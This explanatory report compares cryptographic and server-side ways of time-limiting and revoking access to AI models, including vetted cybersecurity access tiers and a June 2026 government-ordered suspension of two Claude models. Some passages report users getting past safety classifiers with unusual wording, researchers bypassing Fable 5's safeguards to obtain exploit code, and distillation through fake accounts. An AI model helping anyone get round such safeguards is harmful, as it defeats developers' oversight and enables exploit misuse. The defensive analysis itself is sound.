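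Someone who sees the value at step 6 can compute step 7, but not step 5. They could try to forge a signature for a message with higher digits. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum that gets smaller when the digits get larger. A forger who raises a digit would have to compute an earlier step in one of the checksum's chains.

This protection can fail if the signer uses the same key for a second message. For every chain, including the checksum's, an attacker can then start from the earlier of the two revealed values. Because the two messages may have low values in different places, the attacker may be able to combine their signatures to forge one on a message the signer never approved.

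A tree of hashes combines many one-time keys under one short public key. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 of them, and one with 20 levels has just over a million, enough to sign a single licence for each of a million chips. The signer has to remember which one-time key comes next. This takes only a few bytes, but it makes several ordinary ways of running a server dangerous:

- **Backups.** Suppose a server makes a backup when the next key is number 500, signs 40 more licences and then crashes. If its administrator restores the backup, the server will use keys 500 to 539 again.
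- **Replicas.** If a company copies the signing key to a second server to handle more requests, both servers will start from the same number.
- **Power failures.** If a server sends out a signature before it saves the new number, a crash between the two steps can make it reuse the key.

NIST therefore requires signers to generate and use these keys inside hardware modules that don't let anyone export the secret part. The module must save its new state in permanent memory before it releases a signature. The ban on export rules out the usual kind of backup, so if the module breaks, all of its unused one-time keys are lost.

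A company that can't accept this has to plan for it from the beginning. SP 800-208 describes a two-level arrangement in which a top-level key signs the public keys of several lower trees, each in its own module. Each module has its own one-time keys, so no two modules can use the same key. If one module fails, the others can keep signing, and chips that check the signatures need only the top-level public key.

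Signers can also avoid the counter by using a stateless scheme, but its signatures are larger. The shortest signatures in NIST's 2024 standard for stateless hash-based signatures are 7,856 bytes, while a stateful signature from a tree with 1,024 one-time keys can be as short as 900 bytes.

### Who has to remember what

The table compares the state in these systems with the state in the expiry and revocation schemes. Some of the failures it lists are inferences from how the systems work.

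| Approach | Who stores what | If lost | If stale or reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-bound key assignment | The customer stores a secret and some table entries | The issuer has to send them again | The customer may compute keys that the issuer has replaced, but gains no extra access |
| Logical key hierarchy | Each member stores their current keys, and the server stores the whole tree | A member needs new keys from the server; if the server loses the tree, it has to set up the group again | A member with old keys can't read new messages |
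| Subset difference | The publisher stores a list of revoked receivers | The publisher no longer knows whom to exclude | Receivers missing from an old list can read new content |
| Attested key release with renewals | The key-release service stores keys and policies, and the customer's program tracks its renewal deadline | The customer can't load the model, or it stops at the next renewal | The service may approve withdrawn software or lapsed customers, and the program may run past its deadline |
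| Google's key service | Several protected machines store keys, usage counts and the latest time observed | Nobody can read the encrypted data | A stopped clock delays erasure; clearing the records destroys the keys |
| Offline licences with fuses | The chip stores the last licence number in fuses and the remaining allowance in temporary memory | The owner loses the allowance and needs another licence | Old licences or used allowances work again |
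| Licences for a random number | The chip stores its current random number and remaining allowance while it has power | The owner needs another licence | An old licence works again if the chip repeats a random number |
| Stateful hash-based signatures | The signer's hardware module stores the secret key and the number of the next one-time key | The signer can't use the remaining one-time keys | The signer may reuse a one-time key, which can let others forge signatures |

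## Time-limited access to capabilities on a hosted service

When a developer runs the model on its own servers or a cloud partner's, most of the trouble with clocks and counters disappears. The customer never has the weights, and the developer keeps the date and the list of authorised customers on machines the customer can't reset.

### Checking every request

A customer's program usually identifies itself with an API key, a long random string that works like a password. Suppose a security company has access to a restricted cybersecurity tier until June 30. Each time a request arrives, the server can enforce this in four steps:

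1. It looks up the API key in a database and finds the account.
2. It checks that the account is active.
3. It checks that the account's tier includes what the customer is asking for.
4. It compares the account's end date with its own clock.

If the developer changes the record on June 12 to end access, the customer's next request fails. Unlike the issuer in a time-bound scheme, the developer doesn't have to replace any keys or send anything to its other customers. The developer can extend access to July 31 just as easily, and the customer keeps the same API key. Restoring an old backup of the records could bring back a permission that the developer had withdrawn, but only the developer can restore one.

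Revoking access can take effect after a short delay. Anthropic's Claude agents, for example, can log in to customers' own systems. When a customer removes one of these connections, Claude stops using it either immediately or within about a minute, depending on the type of connection.

Step 3 is difficult because a restricted ability on a hosted service is part of the same model that answers ordinary questions. A file of weights is either encrypted or not, but here the server has to recognise when a request calls for the restricted ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests and answers and block them. Classifiers make mistakes, and users can sometimes get past them with unusual wording. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which makes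 them harder to evade but annoys legitimate users.

The security proofs for key assignment don't help here, because someone who tricks a classifier gets the restricted ability without any key.

### Tokens that work until they expire

Looking up every customer in a database takes time, and it fails when the database is unreachable. Many services use signed tokens to avoid this. A login server checks the customer once, then issues a short, digitally signed text containing the account, its permissions and an expiry time. Any other server can verify the signature with a public key and compare the expiry time with its own clock. If a customer alters the expiry time, the signature becomes invalid.

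A token has the same weakness as a time-bound secret. If the developer withdraws a customer's permission a minute after issuing a token, a server that checks only the signature and the time will keep accepting the token until it expires. Developers limit the damage by giving tokens short lifetimes.

Many companies already have a system that issues signed identity documents to their software. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how a customer's program can exchange one of these documents for a temporary access token. Anthropic checks the document against rules the customer has set up before issuing the token. The customer can choose a token lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours, and the default is one hour. Anthropic also normally limits the token's lifetime to twice the time left on the identity document, so a document with ten minutes left produces a token that lasts at most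 20 minutes.

If the customer no longer trusts one of its programs, it can archive the rule that lets the program obtain tokens. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, this stops new tokens immediately, but existing ones remain valid until they expire. The program could therefore keep using its token for up to an hour with the default token lifetime, or up to a day with the longest.

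Other services combine tokens with a check of current records. In OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, tokens last at most one hour, and the usual project, account and policy checks still apply to every request. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, issues tokens that last up to 15 minutes. Deleting the policy behind a token prevents new tokens from being issued, but existing ones work until they expire unless the customer disables the underlying API key.

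A program that runs for 90 days on one-hour tokens, and renews each one two minutes before it expires as Anthropic's software does, needs more than 2,200 tokens. A single time-bound secret could replace them all. But the program has to contact the service anyway to use the model, so renewal adds very little work, and the service can refuse each time.

### Current access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most capable cybersecurity models to selected customers, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls "selective access".

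Anthropic's November 2026 release offers one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when Fable's safeguards flag a request, most Claude applications pass it to a less capable model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in these fields and is available only to vetted applicants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos on a test of scientific work, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

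Applicants can join a programme for cybersecurity or one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers that cover Mythos 5.2 and several other recent models. The last row of the table applies to customers who use the models through the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
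|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks and developing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
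| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| API keys | Must expire within seven days; not allowed after December 15, 2026 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Every applicant must verify their identity and describe their security work. Organisations that apply for the two higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. An approval covers one organisation's account and, by default, only work on its own systems. A company that wants to serve clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme if it starts without it. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain prohibited in every tier.

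Anthropic gives no duration or renewal date for an approval on this page, though the separate programme terms that applicants accept may include one. The company reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email sent in September before the three tiers existed, contains a similar warning and no end date.

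The clearest time limits in the programme therefore apply to credentials rather than permissions. A stolen Defense Access key stops working within seven days, but the approved customer can create another. Under a 90-day licence, by contrast, the customer's own right to use the model expires.

OpenAI has comparable programmes for biology. It offers vetted organisations a trusted access tier for using its mainline models in the life sciences, and asks them for details about themselves and their planned uses. It has a separate process for access to GPT-Rosalind, which it recommends for frontier research. OpenAI also describes a special access programme through which selected institutions that have service agreements with the company can get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful applications. OpenAI considers these institutions' biosafety and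 security controls before admitting them, monitors them for abuse afterwards, and still blocks answers associated with weapons.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 suddenly in June 2026. It had released both on June 9, with Mythos 5 going only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received an export control directive from the US government. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

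According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer, Americans included, and left its other models running. The company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

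Anthropic also had to involve the cloud companies that offer its models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces an overnight notice from Amazon Web Services, which Anthropic had asked to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often.

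Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

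Anthropic could shut down the models quickly because all requests went through servers that it or its partners controlled. It couldn't block only foreign nationals, because the servers lacked the nationality information needed to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A key assignment scheme would have had the same problem unless the issuer had put foreign nationals in separate classes from the start.

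Anthropic wasn't using keys with fixed intervals, so how they would have worked in this episode is an inference. If it had given customers secrets for 90 days of access starting on June 9, the shutdown would have been easy on a hosted service, because the servers could have rejected every key for the two models. The partial return of Mythos 5 would have been harder. Customers with the same tier and dates share a secret, so the servers would have had to check accounts as well to tell an approved US organisation from any other customer. The 90 days would also have kept running during the shutdown. To make up for the lost time, Anthropic would have had to send out new secrets, whereas a server with account records needs only a new end date.

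If customers had been running the weights on their own machines, their secrets would have worked for 86 days after June 12, and probably only attested hardware could have stopped customers from using models they had already decrypted.

### What derived keys could add

Anthropic's programmes would fit a time-bound scheme quite well. The three cybersecurity tiers seem to form a simple hierarchy, and the life sciences programme could be a separate class. The two-level encryption scheme would need about 174,000 public values, or 5.6 megabytes, to cover a year of weekly periods, which would match the seven-day limit on API keys.

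But the period keys would have nothing to decrypt. A customer could only use one as a password, to prove to the server that they belong to a certain tier this week. The server can look that up in the customer's account, along with other details that a tier and a date can't express. For example, if an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its 75 users in the Claude Console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Enforcing this requires an up-to-date count of users, which Der doesn't have. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge many customers by how much they use a model, so their servers have to identify which account to bill.

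Credentials that a server can check without a central database are still useful, partly because they can keep working when the login server fails. If Anthropic's software can't renew a token two minutes before it expires, it keeps using the old one for about another 90 seconds. A daily period key could cover a much longer login outage. It wouldn't help if the model's own servers were down, and a developer could get the same effect by issuing tokens that last a day.

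Period keys would also let an AI service store fewer records, as Briscoe proposed for his online game. But each server would need the current keys to check the ones customers present, and someone who broke into one server could use those keys to pose as a customer. A server that checks signed tokens stores only a public key, which can't be used to create new tokens.

Derived keys might offer more privacy than ordinary accounts, because a server could confirm that a request came from one of the customers who share a secret without learning which one. This is an inference from the definition of the schemes, and billing records or network addresses could still identify the customer. Such anonymity would also conflict with how developers now control risky capabilities. Anthropic, for example, verifies who its customers are and, by default, keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for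 misuse.

### What users do with the answers

Expiry on a hosted service stops a user from making new requests, whereas a user with decrypted weights can keep running the model. But no key controls what an authorised user does with the model's answers. If a security company uses the model to find a vulnerability on June 29 and its access ends on June 30, it can still fix the flaw, publish it or sell it in July.

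Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can reproduce part of the model through distillation, which means training another model on those answers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes people doing this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and warns that they could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has made one common technique harder by preventing new API accounts from keeping the record of Claude's reasoning when they edit earlier parts of a conversation. Closing a fake account stops it from collecting more answers but does not affect a model already trained on the answers it collected.

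A developer can reduce these risks by limiting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harmful tasks. Anthropic therefore works with security companies that run Mythos 5 inside their own products. A customer might get a list of suggested patches but couldn't ask the model to write an exploit.

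The Cyber Verification Program has similar rules for companies that serve clients. In a managed service, the client receives only finished work that the company's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. However, an attacker can use even a finished patch to find the flaw in copies of the software that haven't been updated.
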